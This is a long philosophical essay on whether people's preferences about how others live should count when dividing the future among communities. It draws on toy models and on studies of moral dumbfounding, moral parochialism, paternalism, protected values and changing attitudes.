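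This is a good reply, but in a large population the rule will rarely count external preferences. Vale and Mere each gain 1 point from their own practice and lose 3 from the other's. If every inhabitant of both territories would prefer both practices to stop, Chang's rule favours stopping. But if even one farmer in Vale would be slightly worse off if they stopped, as someone always will be among trillions of people, the rule ignores all the external preferences. It then counts only the 1 point each territory gains from its own practice, so it favours carrying on.

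The others could compensate him, and the woman's neighbours could compensate her. She would give up her prayers for anything over 40 points, and together the neighbours would pay up to 50. If each paid the equivalent of 0.45 points, she would gain 5 and each neighbour 0.05, and nobody would have a complaint under Chang's rule. So the rule stops the neighbours from banning the prayers but still lets them offer her compensation, though she might find the offer insulting.

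### Convictions and preferences

So far, each neighbour's objection has counted in the sum as a preference worth 0.5 points. The neighbours might not describe it that way. They believe that the prayers wrong God, which is a claim about what is right, not a request to have a preference satisfied.

Suppose a drug could stop people minding how their neighbours live. The man who simply finds his neighbour's plastic grass ugly might gladly take it, since that would solve his problem. The woman's neighbours would refuse, because they think her prayers would still be blasphemous even if they stopped caring. At best, the 0.5 points measure how much the prayers upset them. Whether they are right about God doesn't depend on how many people agree with them, so the religious case for stopping the prayers doesn't get stronger as the town grows.

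People with moral convictions may therefore object whether the planner counts their preferences about other people's lives or excludes them. Suppose one planner tells a campaigner against slavery that he weighed her objection and it narrowly lost to the slaveholders' profits, and another tells her that he left it out because it was external. Neither planner has addressed whether slavery is wrong. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought a utilitarian would be "rather eccentric" to use Barry's judgement as an ingredient in the utilitarian's own judgement about social welfare.

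Dworkin made a related argument about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less. The Nazi's preference is really a rival theory of justice, so a utilitarian has to regard it as false and can't satisfy it as he would a taste for ice cream. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* doubts that satisfying it would involve a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference outweighed the others, he would get his policy on utilitarian grounds, which his own theory rejects. Chang agrees there is no contradiction, but thinks such a utilitarian becomes partly a pollster, who carries out views he believes are false because they are popular. Chang also notes that Dworkin's reasoning would exclude every theory of justice except utilitarianism, including attractive ones.

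If the planner can neither weigh a conviction nor discount it, he has to consider whether it is true, which dividing the future was meant to avoid. A division can still let the neighbours try to convince the woman, and let Mill's missionaries travel. But a rule that allows only persuasion is not neutral between them and her. People who believe that heresy sends millions to hell will see it as a decision against them.

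### What each filter would mean for a division

We can filter out preferences by their content (hostile ones), their form (all those about other people), or their basis (those that rest on moral or political beliefs). The three methods give quite different results.

| Preference | Leave out hostile preferences | Leave out preferences about others | Leave out moral beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a rival region's misery | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
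| No heresy anywhere, out of love for the heretics | Counted | Ignored | Ignored |
| No torture anywhere | Counted | Ignored | Ignored |
| Finding another region's way of life ugly | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
| Keeping the Sabbath on one's own planet | Counted | Counted | Ignored, unless we follow Chang |

Leaving out hostile preferences would protect a region's inhabitants from spite and envy, but not from outsiders who want to rescue them from their way of life. This protection is weak because outsiders will usually outnumber the inhabitants.

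Excluding only moral beliefs gives the strangest results. A man's objection to other people's plastic grass would count because he finds it ugly, but a campaigner's moral objection to slavery would not. This rule would also ignore a community's religious reasons for wanting its own planet, which are among the best reasons for dividing the future at all.

The case for dividing the future is strongest if preferences about how others live don't count at all, because each region would then have to justify its way of life only to the beings it affects. This would not justify unlimited control over a region, since its inhabitants' own interests still count. A treaty based on this view should let inhabitants leave and forbid their rulers to torture them. It would also have to specify which beings count as inhabitants, and the signatories would probably argue about that more than about the borders.

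All three methods also need someone with the authority to apply them. In the toy model with 100 regions, suppose that A's aversion to B's way of life is 3 and B's aversion to A's is 0.2. An arbiter who ignored both aversions would treat the two communities' claims as equal and give each 50 regions. This has the advantage of removing any reason to exaggerate an aversion. But by A's own standards the even split scores −100, which is worse than the −80 it could expect from fighting on equal terms in a war that left a fifth of the regions empty. A would need at least 55 regions to do as well by settling. A's members will still act on their aversion unless they accept the arbiter's reasons for ignoring it.

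## Why people condemn conduct that harms no one else

Whether community A in the toy model could live with B's way of life in another galaxy depends partly on why A's members object to it. An objection based on a mistaken fear may disappear when they learn the facts, and one based on worry about their own town may fade with distance. But if they think B's conduct is wrong wherever it happens, moving it to another galaxy will not satisfy them.

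### Flags, dogs and a chicken

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the richer south; and Philadelphia. In each city they spoke to 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 60 children aged 10 to 12, half of them from richer families and half from poorer ones.

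The interviewers told stories about acts that tend to offend people but hurt nobody else. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. In a story told only to adults, a man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

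After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the listener to see the act, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described two foreign countries, one where people often do such things and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one was bad. Someone who calls a foreign custom bad, though it doesn't affect her, comes close to having a nosy preference about a distant region.

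| Adults, average of the five stories | Would stop or punish the person | Call it a bad custom in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% |

Social class mattered more than nationality. Poorer adults in Philadelphia answered much like poorer adults in Recife, and very differently from students at a nearby university. Children were stricter than adults. On the four stories that both groups heard, children called the custom bad in 69% of cases and adults in 39%, though some children heard a substitute for one story.

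Most of the adults who condemned these acts were not thinking of a victim. Adults mentioned possible harm to someone other than the actor in only 13% of cases. Haidt and colleagues also examined just the cases where the listener had said that the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see. In those cases, the poorer adults in Philadelphia still said 60% of the time that the act would be bad as a custom in another country, compared with 10% for the students.

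People can be bothered by an act without condemning it. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them, slightly more than the 61% among poorer adults in Recife. But the students mostly treated their discomfort as their own problem, like the man who finds plastic grass ugly but leaves his neighbour alone.

Haidt and colleagues also sorted all the answers, from adults and children together, by how people answered both main questions. In 31% of cases, people would neither interfere nor call the custom bad abroad. In another 12%, they would enforce the rule at home but accept that other countries did things differently. Neither attitude would hinder dividing the future. In 14%, people thought the act wrong everywhere but would leave the person alone, so they might dislike a division and still keep to it. The remaining 43% are the difficult cases, because people thought the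 act wrong everywhere and wanted somebody to stop it.

Even this group may be less difficult than it looks, because the question about punishment was about the person in the story, not the foreigners. Someone who would punish a dog-eater in Recife might not want to send police to another country. The groups were also small, and the interviewers recruited participants in different ways. The poorer adults in Porto Alegre, for example, were maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of participating students, and may have wanted to seem respectable.

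### Keeping the verdict after losing the reasons

Haidt then tested how people defend such verdicts. In a 2000 study never published in a journal, he and his colleagues Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard three stories, about a man who can save his wife only by stealing a drug, about incest and about cannibalism. The experimenters also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited the students to drink it, and asked them to sign away their souls. They expected the students to reason calmly about the stolen drug, but to reject the rest without being able to explain why.

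In the famous incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When a student condemned them, an experimenter played devil's advocate and pointed out, for instance, that Julie could not have become pregnant. The share of students who said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the rest ran out of reasons but still insisted that it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that a flash of revulsion usually produces the verdict, and that people look for reasons afterwards, mostly to persuade others.

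If he was right, we should not expect explanations to change many verdicts. Harsanyi wanted to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, but dumbfounded people keep their verdict even after conceding the facts. Vale's people might learn everything about Mere's bliss machines, lose every argument, and still object as strongly as before.

### Did they believe that nobody was harmed?

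Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never really accepted the facts of the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the two would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 for the claim that nobody close to them would suffer any bad consequences.

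Royzman and colleagues next repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned Julie and Mark. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. These answers look like dumbfounding, but when the interviewers then asked what the students believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, who all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

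In the third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over six weeks to find how many condemn the act without any reason. They looked for students who believed that Julie and Mark had harmed nobody and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Only 14 students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the couple. After interviews, one student, about 2% of the sample, still condemned the couple and could not reconcile this with his other beliefs.

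The studies are small, but they make it hard to read the original result as proof that reasons play no part. They are less reassuring about people's willingness to leave each other alone. Royzman and colleagues counted a student as having a reason if she thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody, and 42% of their sample took this view. Such a student isn't dumbfounded, but she might object to harmless conduct even in a distant galaxy. When the researchers asked why, about 71% of those who held this view mentioned bad consequences for people in general, such as what would happen if everybody ignored the norm. Those consequences would fall on the society where people broke the norm, so these students might drop their objection if the distant society turned out to be doing well.

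People may also see harm in an act because they condemn it. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), the psychologists Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies in which people saw victims in supposedly victimless wrongs such as masturbation. Thinking about these wrongs also made people think of harm and see more suffering. This seemed to happen automatically, which suggests that people do not simply invent victims to win an argument.

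Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. They argue that the belief still counts as a reason if the students sincerely held it. That is a fair point about dumbfounding, but for a division of the future, it matters a great deal whether the belief or the condemnation came first. Good evidence from Mere could change the minds of people in Vale if their belief in harm produces the condemnation, but they will doubt that evidence if the condemnation produces the belief.

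### Later work on dumbfounding

Nearly all the participants in these interviews were American students. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for dumbfounding in China, India and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. After reading counterarguments, participants chose whether to say that the act was not wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding. Half of the 42 Chinese students who read four stories gave it at least once, as did 89 of the 181 Indians. The rate for a single story ranged from 9%, for the son who broke his promise, to 38%, for a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a corpse.

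McHugh and colleagues also defended dumbfounding against Royzman's method of excluding people who have reasons. They had found in earlier work that half of its exclusions were mistaken, compared with fewer than a tenth under their own stricter criteria. So some people do seem to condemn things without being able to name a reason, though a participant who is tired of answering questions might also pick "I can't think of a reason" to save effort.

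Their results do not show that dumbfounding is especially common for harmless acts. In India, 26% were dumbfounded about pushing a man off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley and saves five others, compared with 24% for the cannibalism and 18% for the incest. The man on the bridge is an obvious victim, so people can fail to give a reason even when a good one is available.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn to recognise acts as wrong the way they learn other categories, by meeting examples. Lessons about a taboo are short, because somebody looks disgusted and changes the subject. McHugh and colleagues cite a Scottish Parliament committee that in 2016 took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Children who grow up with a taboo may therefore learn that an act is wrong without ever hearing a reason.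 A ban in Vale on all discussion of Mere's machines would have the same effect.

People may also be judging the person rather than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants had more trouble justifying their verdict on a harmless offence than on a harmful one, but much less trouble justifying their view of the person who committed it. A man who has sex with a chicken has hurt nobody, but people may feel they have learned something about him.

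### Four explanations

The best-known explanation of these verdicts starts from disgust. According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with other psychologists, evolution has prepared people to moralise several kinds of concern, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Someone who eats his dog violates purity because he seems to degrade himself. In a study of 3,902 people in 19 countries, described in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, purity was the concern most strongly related to differences between cultures, and people in less Western and less wealthy societies endorsed it more.

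Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, deny both that people condemn acts they see as harmless and that moral judgment rests on separate foundations. They think that people condemn an act when they see it as harming a vulnerable victim, and that condemning it makes them see more harm, in a loop that can drive two groups further apart. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, defenders of moral foundations theory accuse Gray of a bait and switch, saying that he sometimes retreats to a weak version of his theory in which harm includes damage to groups, institutions or the spirit. The complaint has force, since if damage to a soul counts as harm, almost any objection to heresy concerns harm. But the weak version may be close to how religious people see the matter. The woman's neighbours in the town of 101 people may fear for her soul just as they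 would fear for her health.

The other two explanations concern what condemnation does for the people who condemn. Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argued in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013) that condemnation helps bystanders choose sides in a fight. If everyone backs their own friends, the sides may be evenly matched and the fight will be long and damaging. If everyone backs the stronger fighter, they create a bully. If everyone turns against whoever broke a known rule, they end up on the same side and the fight is soon over. Almost any rule will do as long as everyone knows it, so a community can easily end up with rules against harmless things.

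Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard proposed in *Moral disciplining* (2022) that puritanical rules protect cooperation. Many people believe that drink, gluttony, casual sex and idleness weaken self-control, and that people without self-control will eventually cheat their partners or neglect their duties. A single evening of drinking may harm nobody, but neighbours condemn it because they think drinking makes people unreliable. People who hold this view would object strongly to machines for constant bliss.

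The explanations make different predictions about conduct in a distant society that can never affect the people who disapprove of it.

| Explanation | Why people condemn a harmless act | What should happen if the act is in a sealed-off society |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | It seems degrading or polluting | Condemnation fades if it depends on picturing the act, but not if people believe in a sacred order that covers the whole universe |
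| Perceived harm | They think that somebody suffers | It fades if they feared for their own community, but not if they see victims in the other one |
| Choosing sides | A shared rule puts bystanders on the same side | It fades, because they will never have to join a fight there |
| Self-control | They think that indulgence makes people unreliable | It fades, because nobody there will ever be their partner |

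The last two predictions are less certain than they look. Knowing why people evolved to condemn things is not enough to predict exactly what triggers condemnation today. People probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar gave them energy, yet they also enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, people who evolved to worry about unreliable neighbours might condemn pleasure-seekers they will never meet. Condemnation of a distant society can also have an audience at home. A politician in Vale who denounces the bliss machines may win votes from people who want to know where she stands on pleasure in Vale.

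If people condemn harmless conduct because they believe it has victims, a firewall could make matters worse. Vale's people could not visit Mere or talk to anyone there, so nothing would correct their picture of its residents as miserable prisoners wired to machines.

### Testing the effect of distance

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested whether people condemn acts less when they happen far away. They questioned 237 adults in a Ukrainian village, two Californian cities, and five small societies in South America, Indonesia and the Pacific. Participants rated seven clearly harmful acts, including theft, wife-beating and rape, on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated each act again, supposing that a local leader had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that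 it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people on the whole judged the acts less bad when they were long ago or far away. A leader's approval clearly had the same effect in four of them.

Fessler and colleagues expected this because condemning someone carries risks, such as making enemies, while the benefits come mostly from local reputation. Construal level theory, a rival idea in psychology, suggests the opposite because it holds that people think about distant events more abstractly and so judge them more by moral principle. Experiments in Israel and Sweden supported it, but attempts to repeat some of that work in the United States and Serbia failed.

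Two critics, Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, objected that most of Fessler's participants had not softened their judgements, and that few had gone from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory requires only a weaker reaction to distant wrongs, not indifference. Among participants who changed their answer for the faraway case, those who became more lenient outnumbered those who became stricter by more than eleven to one. Distance does tend to weaken condemnation, then, but for most people in this study it made no difference that the scale could detect.

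A later study, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Participants, 69 in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul, rated the acts in six of the stories on a nine-point scale, where 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. When the act happened in a distant society, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul. If we measure condemnation by how far a rating falls below neutral, distance reduced it by about 8% in Los Angeles and 20% in Seoul.

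Reductions of this size would rarely be enough to make a division better for both communities than an empty universe. As a rough illustration, if distance reduced both aversions in the toy model by a fifth, aversions of 1.1 would fall to 0.88, just low enough for some division to be better for both. Aversions of 3 would fall to 2.4, which is still far too high. But a moral rating is not the same thing as an aversion, and another society on Earth is much closer than a galaxy that nobody can reach.

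These acts all had real victims, so the results are weak evidence about heresy or bliss machines. Perceived injustice seems to make a large difference. In the experiments in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, people usually treated unjust harm as objectively wrong, even where local customs differed, but did so much less often when they saw no injustice in the harm. We therefore expect distance to weaken condemnation more when the act has no victim.

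In the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, Haidt and colleagues asked whether each act was wrong at all before asking about the foreign countries. Averaged over the three cities, students called 54% of the acts at least a little wrong, but called only 23% of them bad customs in another country. Among poorer adults the figures were 85% and 66%, a much smaller drop. The two questions differ in wording, and some people may have thought an act slightly wrong without thinking that a country should be blamed for it. Still, the results suggest that many people treat rules about harmless conduct as local, and that whether they do depends a great deal on how they grew up.

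Private thoughts are a more extreme test, since nobody else can observe them. In *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly people of various religions and countries condemn immoral thoughts, and found that Americans were generally less condemning than members of the same religion elsewhere. A person who condemns a neighbour's thoughts may fear what the neighbour will do next, but nobody in Vale needs to fear that from Mere. If she thinks the thought itself is a sin, though, she objects to something she cannot see and that does not affect her, so a sealed border between galaxies would not address her objection.

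## How strong, how far-reaching and how lasting these preferences are

People who object to what happens behind a sealed border may still accept a division if they want their own regions much more than they mind the others, if they care only about what their neighbours do, or if their descendants stop caring. Nobody has tested this for a division of galaxies, but researchers have studied how people treat strangers' choices and how attitudes to private conduct have changed over the past few decades.

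### Limiting a stranger's choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months; €2 now and €12 in six months; or €4 now and €2 in six months. Participants could remove options, send advice, or leave the menu alone. They removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. Only 38% of participants never removed anything.

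Most participants meant well. When they removed an option, they said 65% of the time that the shorter menu was better for the stranger, and about a quarter of the time that it was worse. They also imposed less patience on strangers who were happy to be impatient than on those who regretted it. But they removed options at least as often when every payment was delayed by a week, so they were not just protecting people from the temptation of instant cash, and they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

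More patient participants demanded more patience of others, and participants tended to assume, wrongly, that strangers would choose much as they did. Ambuehl and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about laws in a neighbouring country. Lighter drinkers were more likely to support higher alcohol taxes there. The taxes would not affect them, so this is close to a nosy preference about another region.

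These participants gave up nothing by interfering, so the experiment shows that the wish to interfere is common, but not how much people would give up to satisfy it. In the toy model with 100 regions, the important quantity is how many regions of its own a community would need to make up for one of its rival's.

A later experiment used larger stakes, though the stranger still bore the cost. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,997 Americans to make decisions for a person on food aid, with a one-in-twenty chance that the person was real. Participants could impose monthly grocery deliveries costing $55 to $75, or let the recipient choose between the groceries and gift cards worth up to $130 that bought almost anything except groceries. About 8% never imposed the groceries, and another 12% did so only when the cards were worth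 nothing. Most stopped imposing them at some value in between. About 13% still imposed the groceries when the cards were worth $130, roughly double what the food cost.

When the two were worth about the same, 52% of participants imposed the groceries. Ambuehl and colleagues estimate that the main reason was a reluctance to let recipients decide, even when participants thought recipients would be better off deciding, and that the figure would fall to 29% without this motive. Spite was rare, since 90% of participants gave the recipient more than half when splitting a separate $50 between the recipient and a random taxpayer.

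Many of them were also mistaken. They overestimated by more than half how much recipients valued the food, and correcting this would also cut the 52% to about 29%. Food aid also comes from taxpayers, who may feel entitled to attach conditions. Neighbours of a region that lives on its own resources would not have that reason to interfere, so the experiment probably overstates how much people would want to control such a region.

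The evidence on whether people like having power over others is mixed. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which a substantial share of people would pay for power over others that brought them no direct benefit. In another experiment, people would pay to give tenants facing eviction a choice between cash and legal help, even when they expected the tenants to take the cash.

People are much more willing to inform strangers than to overrule them. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each was matched with a stranger who was about to gamble on an even chance of $10 or nothing instead of taking a safe $4. The stranger had the odds wrong and would have preferred the $4 if he had known them. About a third of the participants who could force him to take the $4 did so, while more than 80% of those who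 could tell him the true odds did. It is encouraging for a division that about two thirds would not overrule a stranger even to give him what he really wanted. But participants did not consider the gamble a sin, so the result may not extend to choices they think are immoral. And if the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* blocked messages between regions, they would also prevent people from informing each other, which most participants chose to do when they could.

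### Objections that no benefit can outweigh

People's views on kidney sales give a better idea of how they weigh a moral objection against a large benefit to others. Almost every country bans paying donors, and several thousand Americans die each year while waiting for a transplant. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) described one of eight possible payment systems to each of 2,666 Americans and asked whether they would support it under five assumptions about how many extra transplants it would produce.

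About 46% favoured payments however many extra transplants they produced, and 21% opposed them regardless. Another 18% switched from opposing payments to supporting them if they produced enough extra transplants. Overall, support rose from 57% when payments produced no extra transplants to about 70% when they produced enough for everyone.

The details of the system mattered more than this modest rise suggests. Support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid the donor than if a public agency did, mainly because people thought it would be unfair for the rich to get kidneys first. In an earlier study by the same economists, *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, the median respondent would accept payments by an agency if they raised the supply of kidneys by six percentage points, but would accept private sales only if they raised it by thirty. So some apparent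 objections to a practice are really about how people carry it out. Mere might satisfy some of its critics in Vale by changing who can enter the bliss machines and on what terms, without shutting any down.

The 2019 study also offered respondents real money if they let the researchers donate to a foundation that supports wider payments to donors. Among those who had opposed payments whatever the benefits, 21% let the donation go ahead, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the firm opponents therefore gave up money for their view. But they live in the country whose law was in question and might need a kidney there themselves, so their objections are not purely about other people's lives.

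Psychologists call values like those of the firm opponents protected values. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described these as absolute values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. Someone who holds a protected value about old forests will say that no economic gain could justify cutting one down. In the toy model, someone with a protected value against a rival's practice would have an infinite aversion to it, so no share of the universe could make up for a single region where it continued.

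Some people may say "never" without thinking very hard. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as dumping factory waste in a river or building a dam that might wipe out many fish. On average, the students said 57% of the acts were unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these acts acceptable. They could do so for about half of the acts, but changed their answers for only about 10% of those they had ruled out.

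Baron and Leshner found in later experiments that people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when a violation was small or unlikely. They conclude that protected values are open to challenge and may not always prevent a negotiated agreement. This seems right for small violations. But students who can imagine a good reason for an act and still call it unacceptable whatever the benefit are not close to compromising, at least not after a 20-minute interview.

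Protected values may be less of an obstacle to dividing the future than their absoluteness suggests, because they often concern what the holder does rather than what happens. Baron and Leshner describe people who would refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase made no difference to any forest. A community with such a value would resemble the Norwegian shoppers who only want to avoid taking part, so it could accept a division.

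Payment may not help when people find the compromise itself offensive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied Palestinians and Israelis considering compromises over issues they held sacred. Adding a material incentive increased violent opposition to a compromise, while a symbolic concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values reduced that opposition. This matters for the bargain in *Stratified Utopia*, which relies on offering people more of what they want.

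### How far concern reaches

Distance weakens condemnation only a little, according to the studies by Fessler, Holbrook and their colleagues. Generosity falls off more clearly, though less steeply than one might expect. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries that contain 85% of the world's population. Interviewers asked them to imagine splitting $1,000 between a stranger and an equally well-off person who was closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion. Another question asked them to split the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

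About 27% of people split the money equally on average, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Across countries, the average share for the foreign stranger was 37.5%. In the simplest version of the economists' model, someone who splits the money this way gives a foreigner 60% of the weight she gives a compatriot, since 37.5 is 60% of 62.5. If her concern adds up person by person and she cares this much about each of a billion foreigners, her total concern for them is 600 times her total concern for a million compatriots. So she could care more about the other regions in a divided future than about her own, even if her concern grew much weaker with distance.

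The survey measured generosity, not disapproval of how others live. Someone who would give a distant stranger half of the money might also let him worship as he likes. But people who shared more equally were more likely to want their government to help the poor abroad and protect the global environment. Concern for strangers can therefore lead people to make political demands about places where they do not live.

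People also value distant places themselves. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the economist Richard Carson and his colleagues asked 1,043 American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was $31, or about $2.8 billion nationwide, although most Americans have never seen that coast. Economists call this existence value, because people will pay for something to exist even if they never use it. Environmental philosophers who want lifeless planets left alone have a similar concern.

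### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Answers to such surveys often vary little with scale. In a 1993 study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They gave different groups different figures for the number of birds.

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
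|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, suggests that people often judge how important a kind of thing is and ignore how much of it is at stake. Critics of the bird study objected that it described even the largest number of birds as only about 2% of the population, so people may reasonably have thought of all three numbers as small. Carson later reviewed many similar studies and found that most detected some sensitivity to scale. People's neglect of scale is real, but the bird study is an extreme case of it.

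The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Someone who paid $80 to save each batch of 2,000 birds would pay $8,000 to save 200,000, but the answer for 200,000 was $88. The two answers are consistent only if she loses nearly all interest in saving more birds after the first batch.

If her concern works that way, it would take little to satisfy in a divided future. If Vale's people felt about bliss machines as she does about drowning birds, and Mere closed the machines in 1% of its galaxies, Vale would get 80/88, or about 91%, of the satisfaction it would get if Mere closed them all.

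But people may instead ignore the number because they mind the thing happening at all. In that case Mere could close 99% of its machines and Vale would be almost as unhappy as before. This is like the fixed cost in the toy model.

We cannot tell from the bird study which of these is right, because each group considered only one total. Researchers would need to ask what people would pay to save the first 2,000 of 200,000 birds, and what they would pay to save the last 2,000 once the rest were safe. Someone who wants to do her part would pay for the first batch and little or nothing after that, while someone who cannot bear any bird drowning would pay most for the last.

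### Do people stop objecting?

Some strong objections to other people's private lives have almost disappeared. Opposition to marriage between black and white Americans was once strong enough for many states to ban it. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of such marriages. By 2021, 94% did.

The World Values Survey has asked similar questions in many countries since 1981, including how far people think divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified. Acceptance has risen a great deal in rich Western countries, but less elsewhere. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the survey's results for 76 countries up to 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The gap had opened mainly between rich Western countries and the others,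 while countries close to each other had become more alike.

This pattern might be stronger in a divided future, where communities would have much less contact than countries do now. But a growing gap in tolerance can also make a division possible. Suppose that communities A and B start with aversions of 1.2 to each other's way of life. The product of their aversions is 1.44, which is above the limit of 1, so no division is better for both than an empty universe. If A's aversion then rises to 3 while B's falls to 0.3, the product is 0.9 and a division becomes possible. If A gets 76 of the 100 regions and B gets 24, A scores 4 and B scores 1.2. No other split into whole regions works, so A gets about three quarters of the universe after becoming less tolerant.

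Age differences may hint at where attitudes are going. In the 60-country survey, Cappelen and colleagues found that a person of 80 typically gave strangers about 4.7 percentage points less than a person of 20. But people may become less generous to strangers as they age, in which case today's young people will too. Experience of democracy was also associated with more equal sharing, even after the economists allowed for age and country. This suggests that a region's form of government could affect how much its people care about outsiders, though the association is statistically significant only after the economists corrected answers that interviewers seemed to have recorded the wrong way round.

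Concern about what other people do can also spread. In 1792, Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the slave trade, mostly from people who would never see a slave ship. Many of their grandparents had bought slave-grown sugar without thinking about it. The campaign, like the wish for no torture anywhere, concerned conduct with obvious victims. Over the past two and a half centuries, people have become more tolerant of other people's marriages and less tolerant of slavery, so we should not expect nosy preferences in general to fade. Objections to victimless conduct may well become rarer, while people come to see victims in practices that earlier generations accepted.

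### Distant galaxies and long reflection

A survey about distant galaxies would be easy to run but hard to interpret. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that people are especially likely to act on "moralistic" goals when they vote, because one vote has little effect on the voter's own interests. Moralistic goals are those that people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests. An opinion about bliss machines in another galaxy would affect the respondent's own interests even less. Many people might call for a universal ban on the machines today, then drop the demand if keeping it meant giving up half of their own planets.

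Present opinions also matter less if people will spend a very long time thinking before they divide anything. Baron argues that moralistic goals often depend on false beliefs, so reflection can weaken them. The food-aid experiment supports him, since better information would have removed nearly half of the restrictions. The students who kept their protected values after finding counterexamples are evidence against this, though 20 minutes is too short to show what very long reflection would do.

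Reflection could also make people care more about other regions. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference to whether we should help somebody, because he found no good reason to treat a child far away differently from one drowning in front of us. Someone who cares only about her own planet might, if his argument convinced her, become unwilling to leave any galaxy to people who would let children suffer there.

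## Should what happens elsewhere change what is best here?

Someone who accepts Singer's argument will care about people in every galaxy, but she may still value each galaxy independently of the others, as total utilitarians do. People who value high average welfare, equality or variety can't. Philosophers have mostly debated these views using examples about having children, but which view is right also affects how easily people who care about the whole universe can accept dividing it.

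### An axiom and what follows from it

In population axiology, philosophers discuss this question in terms of an axiom called separability. Take any two populations, X and Y, and a third, Z, each of whose members exists and fares equally well whether we choose X or Y. Separability requires that X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. If separability holds and Z is everyone in other galaxies, we can decide what is best in ours without knowing anything about them.

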